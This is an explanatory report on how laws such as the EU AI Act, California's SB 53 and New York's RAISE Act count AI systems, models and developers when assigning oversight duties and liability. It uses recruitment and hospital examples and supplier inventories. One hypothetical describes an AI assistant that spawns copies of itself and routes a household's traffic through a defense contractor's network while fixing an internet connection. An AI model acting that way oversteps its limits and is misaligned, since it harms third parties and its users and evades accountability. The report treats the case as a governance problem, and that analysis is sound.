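# Deciding what counts as one AI system when assigning oversight duties and liability

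## What a compound AI system is and what depends on counting it

A compound AI system combines several AI models, software tools, data sources or agents into a working whole. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of more than 220 papers, traces the term to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab. Such systems are now the norm, and *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, describes stand-alone AI as rare.

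This creates a counting problem for the law. The European Union's 2024 AI Act attaches many of its duties to "an AI system" and to the companies that supply or use it, so someone has to decide which parts belong to the system before anyone can identify the duties. A court faces a related problem after harm occurs, when it has to decide what was defective and who pays.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are AI systems in categories for which it requires risk management, logging, human oversight and other safeguards. Recruitment software is one such category. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, the rules for that category start to apply on 2 December 2027. Companies that sell or use hiring software have until then to decide what their systems include.

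### One request through a compound system

A hiring manager asks an AI assistant to find candidates for a software engineering post. Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025) used this example in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, when Google launched a standard for communication between agents. The manager sees one chat window, but several kinds of software process the request.

The central component is a model, in this case a large language model, which is a program trained on a large body of text. It takes in text and produces more by predicting what comes next. Its training data end at some date, so it has no information about this week's applicants.

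A retrieval tool fills that gap. Chen and colleagues describe the usual method. Before any request arrives, the tool cuts the stored documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When the manager's request comes in, the tool turns it into a vector too and scores every chunk by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is higher when they point in closer directions. The model receives the top *k* chunks together with the request. A résumé ranked *k* + 1 never reaches the model, so this seemingly minor component can determine who gets considered.

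An agent is a model with tools and some freedom to use them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists what sets agents apart from other AI systems: they plan, call outside software, carry out intermediate steps without a human approving each one, change things outside themselves, and adjust the plan after seeing the results. In the paper's recruitment example, an agent screens and ranks CVs, books interviews through a calendar program and drafts rejection emails.

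When a task is too large for one agent, an orchestrator splits it up and starts other agents, called sub-agents, to work on the parts. The orchestrator may be ordinary software or a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes a working example, in which a lead agent analyses the user's prompt, devises a strategy and launches several specialised sub-agents that search in parallel. In the hiring case, one sub-agent might search the company's own database while another searches public profiles. The orchestrator collects the results, has the sub-agents search again if they seem to have found too little, and has a model write the shortlist.

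After the interviews, the manager wants background checks, which an external agent run by another company may handle. Under Google's protocol, the manager's agent is the "client" and the outside one is the "remote" agent. The remote agent publishes a card, a small structured file that lists its capabilities. The client agent uses such cards to pick a suitable partner, hands over the task and gets back the result. The two need not share memory, tools or context, so the hiring company may receive a background report without seeing the model or the data behind it. Such arrangements will probably become more common. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the protocol is moving to the Agentic AI Foundation, and open standards like it could spare businesses from building a custom connection for each pair of agents.

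Chen and colleagues compress all this into a formula:

Compound AI system = *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*)

*L* is the set of language models, *C* is the set of other components, and *D* is the design that connects them. *D* matters as much as the other two because the same models and tools can produce a different shortlist when connected differently. But the formula takes the contents of *L* and *C* as given. A regulator still has to decide whether the background-check agent belongs in *C* or is something outside the system that it interacts with, and the formula has no term for who owns or controls each part.

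### The legal vocabulary

Engineers and lawyers divide AI systems into different parts. The AI Act, for example, does not define "AI agent". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model able to perform many different tasks, and will count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

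The Act's definitions are in its third article, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces with the 2026 amendments. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that may operate with more or less autonomy and that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. This definition covers both a résumé screener and a hiring platform, but it doesn't specify where one AI system ends and the next begins.

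The provider is the person, company or other body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it, paid or free, under its own name or trademark. The deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. One company can be both, because under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. One product can also have two providers. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent running on another firm's general-purpose model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, and that a different company may be responsible for each.

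The intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of that use. A regulator determines it from the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents, not from what the provider privately had in mind. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses count as part of the purpose if the provider presents the system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude them. For example, if a provider's advertising shows its chatbot ranking job applicants, a sentence in the terms of service excluding that use will not help. The guidelines are a draft and, even in final form, will not bind the courts.

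### Two running cases

The appliedAI Institute, which runs training on the AI Act with funding from the Bavarian government, describes a large organisation whose human-resources platform has four AI modules. The platform's main vendor supplies it as online software. Each module has its own risk class when considered alone.

| Module and task | Who supplies it | Risk class taken alone |
|---|---|---|
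| Résumé screener, which filters applications | The platform vendor | High-risk |
| Video-interview module, which evaluates candidates | A third party, through the vendor's platform | High-risk |
| Language-model assistant, which drafts interview notes | The employer, which built it in-house | Transparency duties only |
| Sentiment dashboard, which summarises candidates' feedback | Another vendor, inside the same platform | Low risk |

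The transparency duty requires the assistant's output to carry a machine-readable mark showing that a machine produced it. The assistant connects to the platform through a plug-in and uses data from the screener and the video module. The dashboard uses the feedback candidates give after their interviews.

Two of the four modules in the table are not high-risk on their own, but appliedAI Institute observes that the platform as a whole serves a single purpose, recruitment, and that this purpose is likely to be high-risk. The classes of the individual modules therefore do not determine the class of the platform.

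The case is a teaching example, but a plausible one. Josh Bersin's *Multi-Agent AI For Talent Acquisition Arrives* (2026) reports that the software company Eightfold has launched an agent that answers candidates' questions about a job and works with its AI interviewer. Eightfold makes both. The appliedAI Institute's case is harder because its modules come from four organisations.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes the other running case, a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates the risk of surgery, the second advises on anaesthetic doses, the third monitors ward patients for deterioration, and the fourth helps manage beds and discharges. Each has passed its own assessment, but the last three each use the output of an earlier one.

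### Three questions that look like one

"How many systems are there?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one of them settles neither of the others.

Asking what counts as one system can mean asking whether the screener, the video module, the assistant and the dashboard form one regulated object, or two, or four. It can also mean asking whether the law should treat the firms behind the modules as a single actor. If the platform vendor bought the maker of the video module, a court might have reason to hold one company answerable for the other, even though the software had not changed. Conversely, companies with no common owner can build parts that work as one system. The Act's definition of a provider refers to a "natural or legal person" or other body, so on its face two subsidiaries of the same group are separate candidates for the role.

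A system can also change after it has been assessed. Schnurr, writing about a similar hiring tool, imagines a vendor who replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, with a large effect on the tool's accuracy, while the name, the supplier and the recruiter's screen stay the same. Under the Act, the tool is no longer the system that passed the assessment if the change is a "substantial modification", which means that the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and that it affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

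*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which all three are mixed together. In 2030 a user lets an AI assistant, Claude, speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service that runs on another company's model. A cluster of cheap open-source agents probes the router, and the home's Alexa coordinates with the rest. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the household has been using a defense contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist. An agent that identified itself as a particular build of Claude approved the routing, but nobody claims that build.

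Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there are in this story. This is hard to answer partly because it is unclear whether eighteen identical copies and their helpers make one system, and which of several companies should be responsible, and for whose output. The unclaimed build also makes it uncertain whether whatever approved the routing was the assistant the user had switched on.

They then separate two reasons for wanting a count. The first, which they call thin identity, is to connect each action to the human or company that should answer for it. The second, thick identity, is to tell the agents themselves apart, so that the law can penalise the right agent and change its behaviour. This second goal depends on their proposal that law should one day impose duties on AI agents directly. The AI Act instead places its duties on people, companies and public bodies, so thin identity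 is the problem that matters for the recruitment platform and the hospital.

### Two ways to draw the boundary wrongly

The system boundary separates the parts that count as the system from everything the system only interacts with. appliedAI Institute warns against drawing this boundary too narrowly or too broadly, and its own platform illustrates what would result from each error.

Suppose a cautious compliance officer at the employer declares everything on the platform to be one high-risk system. The sentiment dashboard then needs risk management, logging and human oversight, although it only summarises how candidates felt about the process. The wide boundary can also put duties on the wrong firm. An employer that regards the whole platform as its own system may take on a provider's duties for tools it only deploys, and try to document a résumé screener whose training data it has never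 seen. Meanwhile, the vendor that has those data may assume the customer is handling the documentation.

Now suppose the officer assesses each module separately. The assistant, taken alone, only has to mark its text as machine-made. But it uses data from the screener and the video module. If the screener underrates applicants with career gaps, and the assistant's draft notes reflect that low score, the recruiter reads the same judgement twice and may mistake the notes for independent confirmation. The screener's assessment covers its rankings, and the video module's covers its evaluations. Nobody has checked how the notes affect the recruiter's decision, which is what matters to the applicant.

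Some evidence suggests that practice errs towards defining the system too narrowly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. These figures don't show how much harm the measures fail to prevent, and a good test of a model may well prevent some failures of the system around it. Still, the gap is wide. The Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, are broader. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that systems that jointly influence a high-risk decision would be assessed as one "complex" system.

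appliedAI Institute advises companies to document and justify where they draw the line, and to check that their contracts allocate the roles of provider and deployer clearly. That is sound as far as it goes, but a company can document a bad boundary just as carefully as a good one. The most convenient line on the recruitment platform follows the vendor's packaging: whatever comes inside the platform is the system, and whatever the customer plugs in is not. That line takes in the dashboard, which ranks nobody, and leaves out the assistant, which puts the other modules' results in front of the recruiter. It makes both errors at once.

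## Deciding which legal question the count must answer

The vendor's packaging is a poor guide to the boundary of the recruitment platform, but no other single boundary would suit every legal purpose either. Suppose the platform vendor belongs to a corporate group, and a sister company trained the general-purpose model on which the résumé screener runs. People with different jobs would have good reasons to count this arrangement differently:

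- A compliance officer who classifies risk has to find the parts that jointly affect who gets hired. The screener, the video module and the assistant may belong in one assessment, whoever made them.
- An official who applies a revenue threshold needs a list of companies. The structure of the software is irrelevant.
- An official who has to work out which authority supervises the screener may need to know whether the same group made both the screener and the model.
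- A judge who compensates a rejected applicant has to find out what was defective and who must pay.

These counts are compatible, just as a married couple can be one household for tax and two voters in an election. Problems arise when someone uses a count made for one purpose to serve another, or when a company picks whichever count costs it least each time. A company that describes its product to one authority as a single service and to another as three should be able to justify the difference by the purposes of the two rules. Anyone counting systems should therefore first state the purpose of the count.

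### The units that different laws use

The EU AI Act uses two units, the AI system and the general-purpose model. Its scope clause names the providers of each, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, explain how the Act came to have both units. Lawmakers began with AI systems, which they judged by context, and made the system's provider the main accountable company. Large general-purpose models became prominent during the negotiations, so lawmakers added parallel rules for models, with thresholds for the computing power used in training.

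Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define their scope first by the model and then by the company behind it. They apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", or more than a hundred trillion trillion calculations. The quoted wording is the same in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

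| Rules | Unit | What brings the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for systems | The AI system | A high-risk intended purpose, such as recruitment |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The model | Systemic risk, with training compute as a proxy |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The model, then its developer | More than 10^26 operations, then more than $500 million in group revenue |

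Both states also count later training. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the model a frontier model, though neither stage would have been enough alone.

The count does not depend on what other companies later build with the model. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A recruitment vendor that rents its model from an unrelated lab can therefore be the provider of a high-risk system in the EU and have no frontier duties in New York.

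That difference makes sense given the harms that each law addresses. The two state laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A screener that unfairly rejects applicants with career gaps falls far below those thresholds. The EU's high-risk rules exist partly to protect such applicants, so their unit has to include whatever influenced the rejection.

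Even laws with similar aims can apply to different units. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that frameworks for frontier AI largely agree on measures such as transparency and risk assessment but differ on what to govern.

### When a subsidiary counts with its group

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The developer's affiliates are whoever controls it, whatever it controls, and anyone else under the same controlling owner, even if the control runs through other companies. A subsidiary's affiliates therefore include its parent company and any other company the parent controls.

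Imagine a lab that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $120 million last year. Its parent, a cloud company, had $300 million, and a sister company that sells recruitment software had $150 million. The lab is a frontier developer because of its model, but with its own revenue it is nowhere near large. Adding the group gives

$120 million + $300 million + $150 million = $570 million,

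so the lab is a large frontier developer. The short definition in Davis Wright Tremaine's summary leaves out the affiliates, and a lab that relied on it would get this wrong.

A developer that crosses the line takes on more duties. Any frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report for a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A large one must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in its transparency reports, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

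The parent and the sister do not acquire these duties merely because their revenue counted, and neither trained a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer also covers a person who "initiated the training", so a parent that ordered the training run might itself be a frontier developer.

The sum can also be uncertain when companies in the group sell to each other. Suppose $90 million of the parent's revenue came from the lab's cloud bill. The group then earned only $480 million from outsiders. The definition refers to what the companies "collectively" had in gross revenues and leaves open whether to subtract sales within the group, so this lab's status depends on how those sales are counted.

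Counting affiliates stops a group from escaping the threshold by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. New York may go further than California because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which could reach companies that cooperate without common ownership. California's list of definitions has no such entry. New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of the developer, which should make undisclosed affiliates easier to find.

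Revenue is still an imperfect measure. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original law used compute costs instead. A developer counted as large if it spent more than $100 million on computing overall and more than $5 million on at least one frontier model. A lab that spent that much of its investors' money but had no sales would have been large under that test. It isn't large under the revenue test unless one of the investors controls it and has enough revenue of its own.

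### Who supervises a system built on its provider's own model

The EU also counts companies together to decide which authority supervises them. National market surveillance authorities normally enforce the AI Act's rules on systems, while the European Commission, through its AI Office, has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. If one company makes both the model and the system, splitting supervision would leave two authorities examining closely connected work by the same people.

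The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, revises Article 75(1). Under the new version, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system based on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, or if the developers were "providers forming part of the same undertaking". An undertaking is an economic unit that the law treats as one actor even if it consists of several companies.

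The plural "providers" in the final text means that companies in one group remain separate providers, though they share a supervisor for this purpose. In the example at the start of this section, the recruitment vendor provides a system and its sister company provides a model. Each keeps its own duties, and the AI Office supervises both. If the vendor had licensed an identical model from an unrelated lab, a national authority would supervise the screener.

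The rule has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI systems related to products under the EU product laws listed in the Act, including the rules on medical devices. They also supervise systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The exceptions do not include recruitment. If a hospital's anaesthetic adviser qualifies as a medical device, a national authority would supervise it even if its vendor had trained the underlying model.

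The AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's undertaking. If an employer buys the recruitment platform from a vendor outside its own group, a national authority therefore oversees how the employer uses the screener, while the AI Office oversees how the vendor built it. A national authority that suspects the vendor of a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

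The choice of supervisor does not depend on how risky a system is. The AI Office supervises a harmless writing aid from a company that trains its own models, but not a high-risk screener built on a licensed model. The choice of supervisor also does not imply that the model and the screener form one system, or that the vendor and its sister company share liability.

The AI Office also has exclusive competence when an AI system is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. Supervision under the AI Act therefore depends partly on how the Commission counts services under a different law.

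### Safari as one browser or three

The Commission had already dealt with such a count under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the most important digital services. A service is presumed to qualify if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version was important enough to qualify. If the Commission had agreed, the iPad and Mac versions could have been exempt from the duties.

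The Commission rejected the argument in its September 2023 designation decision. It treated the versions of Safari as one service because people use Safari for the same purpose, browsing the web, on every device. It also pointed to Apple's advertising, which used the line "Same Safari. Different device."

This is a sensible test for a law about market access. A website operator who wants to reach Safari's users has to deal with Apple on all three devices, and differences in the code do little to change that. Those differences could matter a lot to an engineer looking for a security fault in the Mac version. When Apple challenged the designation decision in court, it contested a parallel finding that the App Store was one service and not five, but it did not contest the Safari count, which therefore rests on the Commission's decision without a court ruling.

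### ChatGPT as a search engine or a larger service

ChatGPT raises a different problem because it combines several functions in one product, rather than running one function on several devices. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first time it had done so for an AI chatbot, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

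ChatGPT's search feature easily met the size threshold on its own. Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* explains that the stricter duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and that OpenAI had reported 120.4 million for search alone. By the time of the designation, the figure was 159.1 million. Counting people who only chat would have raised the total but not changed the result.

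Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less certain. They observe that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because the chat interface does not always search the web, but that the decision does not appear to separate the functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. That precedent could also support Stan's narrower reading.

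Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be covered without being designated separately. OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and the chat function may be one of those. This seems the better approach for risk assessment. When people use ChatGPT's search, a model selects and ranks the sources and writes the answer. An assessment that covered only retrieval would miss errors that the model introduces afterwards, much as separate assessments of the recruitment modules would miss what the assistant does with their scores.

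Stan points out that the platform label would also have given OpenAI a safe harbour, a rule that shields some online services from liability for content. Someone could reasonably want the risk assessment to cover the chat function and still object to a classification that gave its output this protection.

The duties start to apply in January 2027, and the status of the chat function is still undecided. The dispute hardly affects supervision under the AI Act, though. OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models it runs on, so under the rule on common development, the AI Office would normally supervise the system anyway.

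It would matter more for a designated search engine that used an unrelated company's model, since the AI Office would then have competence only under the rule on very large services. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's related view that large AI models could fall under the Digital Services Act if a company integrated them into a service the Commission had already designated. The same model could then count as part of a social network in one product and as part of a search engine in another.

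### Regulating the developer instead of the model

If models and services are so hard to count, a legislator might prefer to regulate companies. Policymakers had mostly debated whether to regulate models or their uses. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced AI, should cover large developers instead. Their proposal doesn't cover every company that sells an AI product.

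One argument for regulating the company rather than the model is that the company is a more stable unit. A developer can fine-tune a model, distil it (train a smaller model on its outputs) or combine it with others, and each step raises the question of whether the result is a new regulated object. A small model can inherit abilities from a much larger one without repeating its training run, and Meyers and colleagues warn that such techniques may quickly make training compute a poor proxy for risk. Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the EU sets compute thresholds, supported their project, but the technical point doesn't depend on that support.

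Some risks also come from how a company works rather than from the products it releases. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) from theft and how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. An authority could inspect a released model thoroughly and learn little about either.

Regulating large developers would also spare small companies and ordinary users. But size is only a rough guide to danger. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

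Some months before Ball and Ramakrishnan, Caputo (2025) raised a problem for any approach that relies on tracking a few large companies. Regulators can track them because pretraining, the initial training on very large amounts of data, takes so many resources. Caputo saw increasing evidence that progress through pretraining was ending, which could spread advanced development across more companies. Pretraining has continued to bring gains in 2026, so that premise now looks weak. But the worry doesn't depend entirely on that premise, because distillation can also give strong abilities to a company that never paid for a giant training run.

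An entity rule still requires counting, but of companies instead of software. The regulator has to decide whether a joint venture belongs to either parent, whether a large investor controls a lab, and whether firms that share researchers and computers are acting together. These questions are familiar from company and competition law, and the answers change less often than a model does. But answering them doesn't help the employer's compliance officer, who still has to decide whether the assistant belongs in the same risk assessment as the screener.

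SB 53 and the RAISE Act compromise by using compute to identify developers and revenue to decide which of them carry the heavier duties. A lab whose models stay below 10^26 operations is therefore outside both laws, however rich its parent is. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Outsiders can easily check a listed group's revenue from its accounts, but the computing power behind a model is much harder to check without the developer's own records.

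## Listing the parts, their suppliers and who controls them

The employer's compliance officer also depends on other companies' records, because other companies supply most of the parts of the recruitment platform. The officer has to find out what each part does before deciding whether the assistant belongs in the same assessment as the screener. The first step is to list anything that might matter, such as an outside background-check agent. The list should be inclusive because listing something does not yet make it part of the system.

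### What to record for each part

A practical way to start is with something that affects a person outside the company, such as a rejection email, and to work backwards through everything that contributed to it. For each part, the officer should record:

- what it does
- who supplies it, and who supplies any model it runs on
- who can configure it, who can update it and who can switch it off
- what data enter and leave it, and where they come from and go
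- what it can do to the outside world, and whether a person has to approve that first
- which contract covers it, and who signed that contract

Three companies may each control a different aspect of a hiring screener, so the list needs to record what each one controls. The employer might set the criteria for a job, the vendor might decide when to install a new version, and a model supplier might be able to retire the underlying model.

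The table below applies this to the recruitment platform. appliedAI Institute describes what the modules do, who supplies them and how they connect, but not who controls them or what the contracts cover. Entries with a question mark are therefore guesses for the officer to confirm.

| Part and function | Supplier | Who controls it | Data in and out | Effect on the outside world | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
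| Core platform, which connects the modules | Platform vendor | Vendor updates it; employer configures it? | Applications, scores and feedback pass through | Sends messages to candidates? | Employer's subscription? |
| Résumé screener, which filters applications | Platform vendor | Vendor updates it; employer sets criteria and can switch it off? | Applications in; results out to recruiter and assistant | Can end an application before a person reads it? | Same subscription? |
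| Video module, which evaluates candidates | Third party | Third party updates it; platform vendor can disconnect it? | Interviews in; evaluations out to recruiter and assistant | Influences who advances | Between third party and platform vendor only? |
| Assistant, which drafts interview notes | Employer | Employer | Data from screener and video module in; draft notes out | Influences the recruiter | None for the assistant; vendor's terms for the plug-in? |
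| Language model under the assistant | Outside lab? | Lab updates or retires it; employer chooses the version? | Prompts with candidates' data in; text out | Only through the assistant | Lab's standard terms? |
| Sentiment dashboard, which summarises feedback | Another vendor | That vendor updates it; employer can hide it? | Candidates' feedback in; summary out | None on individual applications? | Through the platform vendor? |

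The rows for the core platform and the language model would be easy to miss because nobody sells them to the employer as hiring modules. The employer built the assistant but probably not the model it runs on, so candidates' data may go to a company that the personnel department has never heard of. If the employer has no contract with the video module's maker, it has to request test results through the platform vendor, who may not have them either.

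### Why the inventory starts with actions

Nannini and colleagues recommend a similar inventory for providers of AI agents, covering every external action an agent can take, every data flow, every connected system and every group of people the agent can affect. They consider this inventory more fundamental than classifying the agent's architecture.

They argue that most agents share one basic design, a language model that calls tools, so the design is a poor guide to which legal duties apply. Those depend on the field the agent works in, what it does there and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens CVs falls under the high-risk rules, while one with the same design that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties.

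This argument is convincing for risk classes, but architecture still matters when deciding what counts as one system. A list of the assistant's external actions would omit its links to the screener and the video module. The inventory will include those links only if the officer records data moving between modules as well as data leaving the platform.

The paper sets out twelve compliance steps, numbered 0 to 11. These bear most directly on the boundary:

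- **Step 0:** Decide how many AI systems the product contains. An orchestrator with three sub-agents could be one system or four, depending on whether the sub-agents are separate products on the market or only internal components.
- **Step 1:** Find out whether the product contains a general-purpose model and who answers for it, and obtain that company's documentation. The system's provider still has to manage risks that the documentation leaves out.
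- **Step 2:** Classify the system. A platform provider that wants to exclude high-risk uses should do so through technical limits as well as contract terms.
- **Step 6:** Decide which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval, and identify the irreversible ones.
- **Step 7:** Restrict permissions outside the model. An agent that summarises email should have a connection that can read messages but cannot send or delete them, because an instruction in the prompt is not a reliable barrier.
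- **Step 9:** Complete the inventory and check each tool against four questions: whether it processes personal data, interacts with a connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector.
- **Step 11:** Save versions of the tool list, the agent's memory and its rules at set intervals, so that later changes become visible.

The inventory oddly comes in step 9, seven steps after the classification that is supposed to rest on it, probably because step 9 is mainly about finding laws other than the AI Act. A co-author's short summary of the paper by Nannini and colleagues has the better order: "Inventory first, classify second." It makes sense to do the inventory even earlier, before step 0, because even the number of systems depends on how the parts connect.

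### Authorization boundaries in US federal computing

US federal agencies have long had to draw boundaries around computer systems built from many parts. Before an agency runs an information system, a senior "authorizing official" must accept the risk of running it, which requires knowing exactly what the system includes. The glossary entry *system boundary*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists "authorization boundary" as a synonym. The boundary includes all the components that the official authorizes and excludes connected systems that have their own authorization.

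The parts inside a boundary are generally under the same direct management, meaning the same people have authority over their budget or operation. Agencies also consider whether the parts serve the same mission, handle similar information and run in a similar environment. When the parts' risk levels differ, an agency can divide the system into subsystems and give each one suitable safeguards, but the whole system takes the risk level of its riskiest part. The agency must also examine the connections between subsystems, because weaknesses can arise there that separate assessments would miss. On the recruitment platform, this would mean examining the link between the screener and the assistant.

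An outside company that processes federal information for an agency must meet the same security requirements as the agency. How much the agency trusts the company depends on how much control the agency has over the service and what evidence the company provides. If the agency doesn't trust the company enough, it can add its own safeguards, accept more risk, find another supplier or do without the service.

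FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services, has recently changed how it sets the scope of an assessment. Under its earlier draft *Authorization Boundary Guidance*, suppliers described their internal components and their connections to external services. *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* then proposed to replace this with "a simple and reasonable test". The current version, *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), launched in June and requires suppliers to include everything "likely to handle" federal customer data or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

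If a third party's product or service meets that test, the supplier has to document four things:

1. how it uses and configures the product
2. why it uses it
3. what it does to reduce the possible effect on customer data
4. which compensating controls it has in place

The supplier must also document how information flows through the whole service. This requirement would be a good model for the recruitment platform's inventory, because the supplier records outside parts without claiming to run them.

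The FedRAMP test depends on what a part can do to the data, not on who owns the part. Applied to candidates' data, it would include the language model the assistant runs on, which a boundary based on common management would probably leave out. But it would also include the sentiment dashboard, which handles candidates' feedback but doesn't rank anyone. The test was written for security, and a screener can keep every CV confidential and intact while ranking the applicants unfairly. For hiring, a better test would be whether a part is likely to influence the decision about a candidate.

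Under the federal practice, an agency can also leave a connected system outside the boundary because someone has authorized that system separately. Many AI services have no comparable approval, so if the employer wants to leave the background-check agent out of its assessment, it should first find out who has assessed that agent and for what use.

### What suppliers disclose

Public documents often won't be enough to fill in the table. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, using public sources and correspondence with developers. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Gaps were much more common in the entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 were empty.

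| What a buyer might want to know | Public information on the 30 agents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Can someone stop the agent? | 20 had a documented way to pause or stop it |
| Has the developer tested its safety? | 25 had no published internal results |
| Has an outsider tested it? | 23 had no information on third-party testing |
| Does the safety report cover the agent as well as its model? | 4 had a report specific to the agent |

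The inventory should also record who can switch off each part separately. According to the Index, some business platforms only let the customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An employer using such a platform could not stop a faulty screener without also stopping the agent that schedules interviews.

Nearly all the agents rely on models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families. Most developers outside the leading AI companies and China build on someone else's model, so two modules from different vendors may run on the same one. If the screener and the assistant share a model, a flaw in it could affect both. The inventory therefore needs to list each module's supplier and the supplier of the model it runs on.

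Staufer and colleagues point out that shared models could make some testing easier, because evaluators can concentrate on a few of them. But testing only the model misses the tools and permissions that a developer adds. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents from templates. It selects an OpenAI model automatically, and the customer configures the agent's task and decides which actions need approval. Neither HubSpot nor the customer could complete the inventory alone, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour.

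These figures probably understate what developers know about their own products. An empty entry means only that the researchers found no public information. The developer may have run tests, and a large customer may be able to get the results under a confidentiality agreement. Only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on their entries. The sample also excludes agents built for a single field, so a dedicated résumé screener would not have qualified. Still, the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about how developers manage the risks. An employer that needs these facts should make disclosure a condition of the purchase, because it has the most bargaining power before it buys.

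### Signs that something is missing

The officer can test the inventory by comparing it with what the platform does. If network records show the assistant sending text to an address that matches no row in the table, the address may belong to a translation service or an error-tracking tool that a developer added without telling anyone, and that service now receives candidates' data. Web access is a likely source of such calls. Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement of how 16 of the 30 agents access and behave on websites, and some business platforms reach the web through another company's scraper or search connector, which makes that company a supplier too. Incoming calls can be harder to attribute because some agents identify themselves to websites as ordinary browsers.

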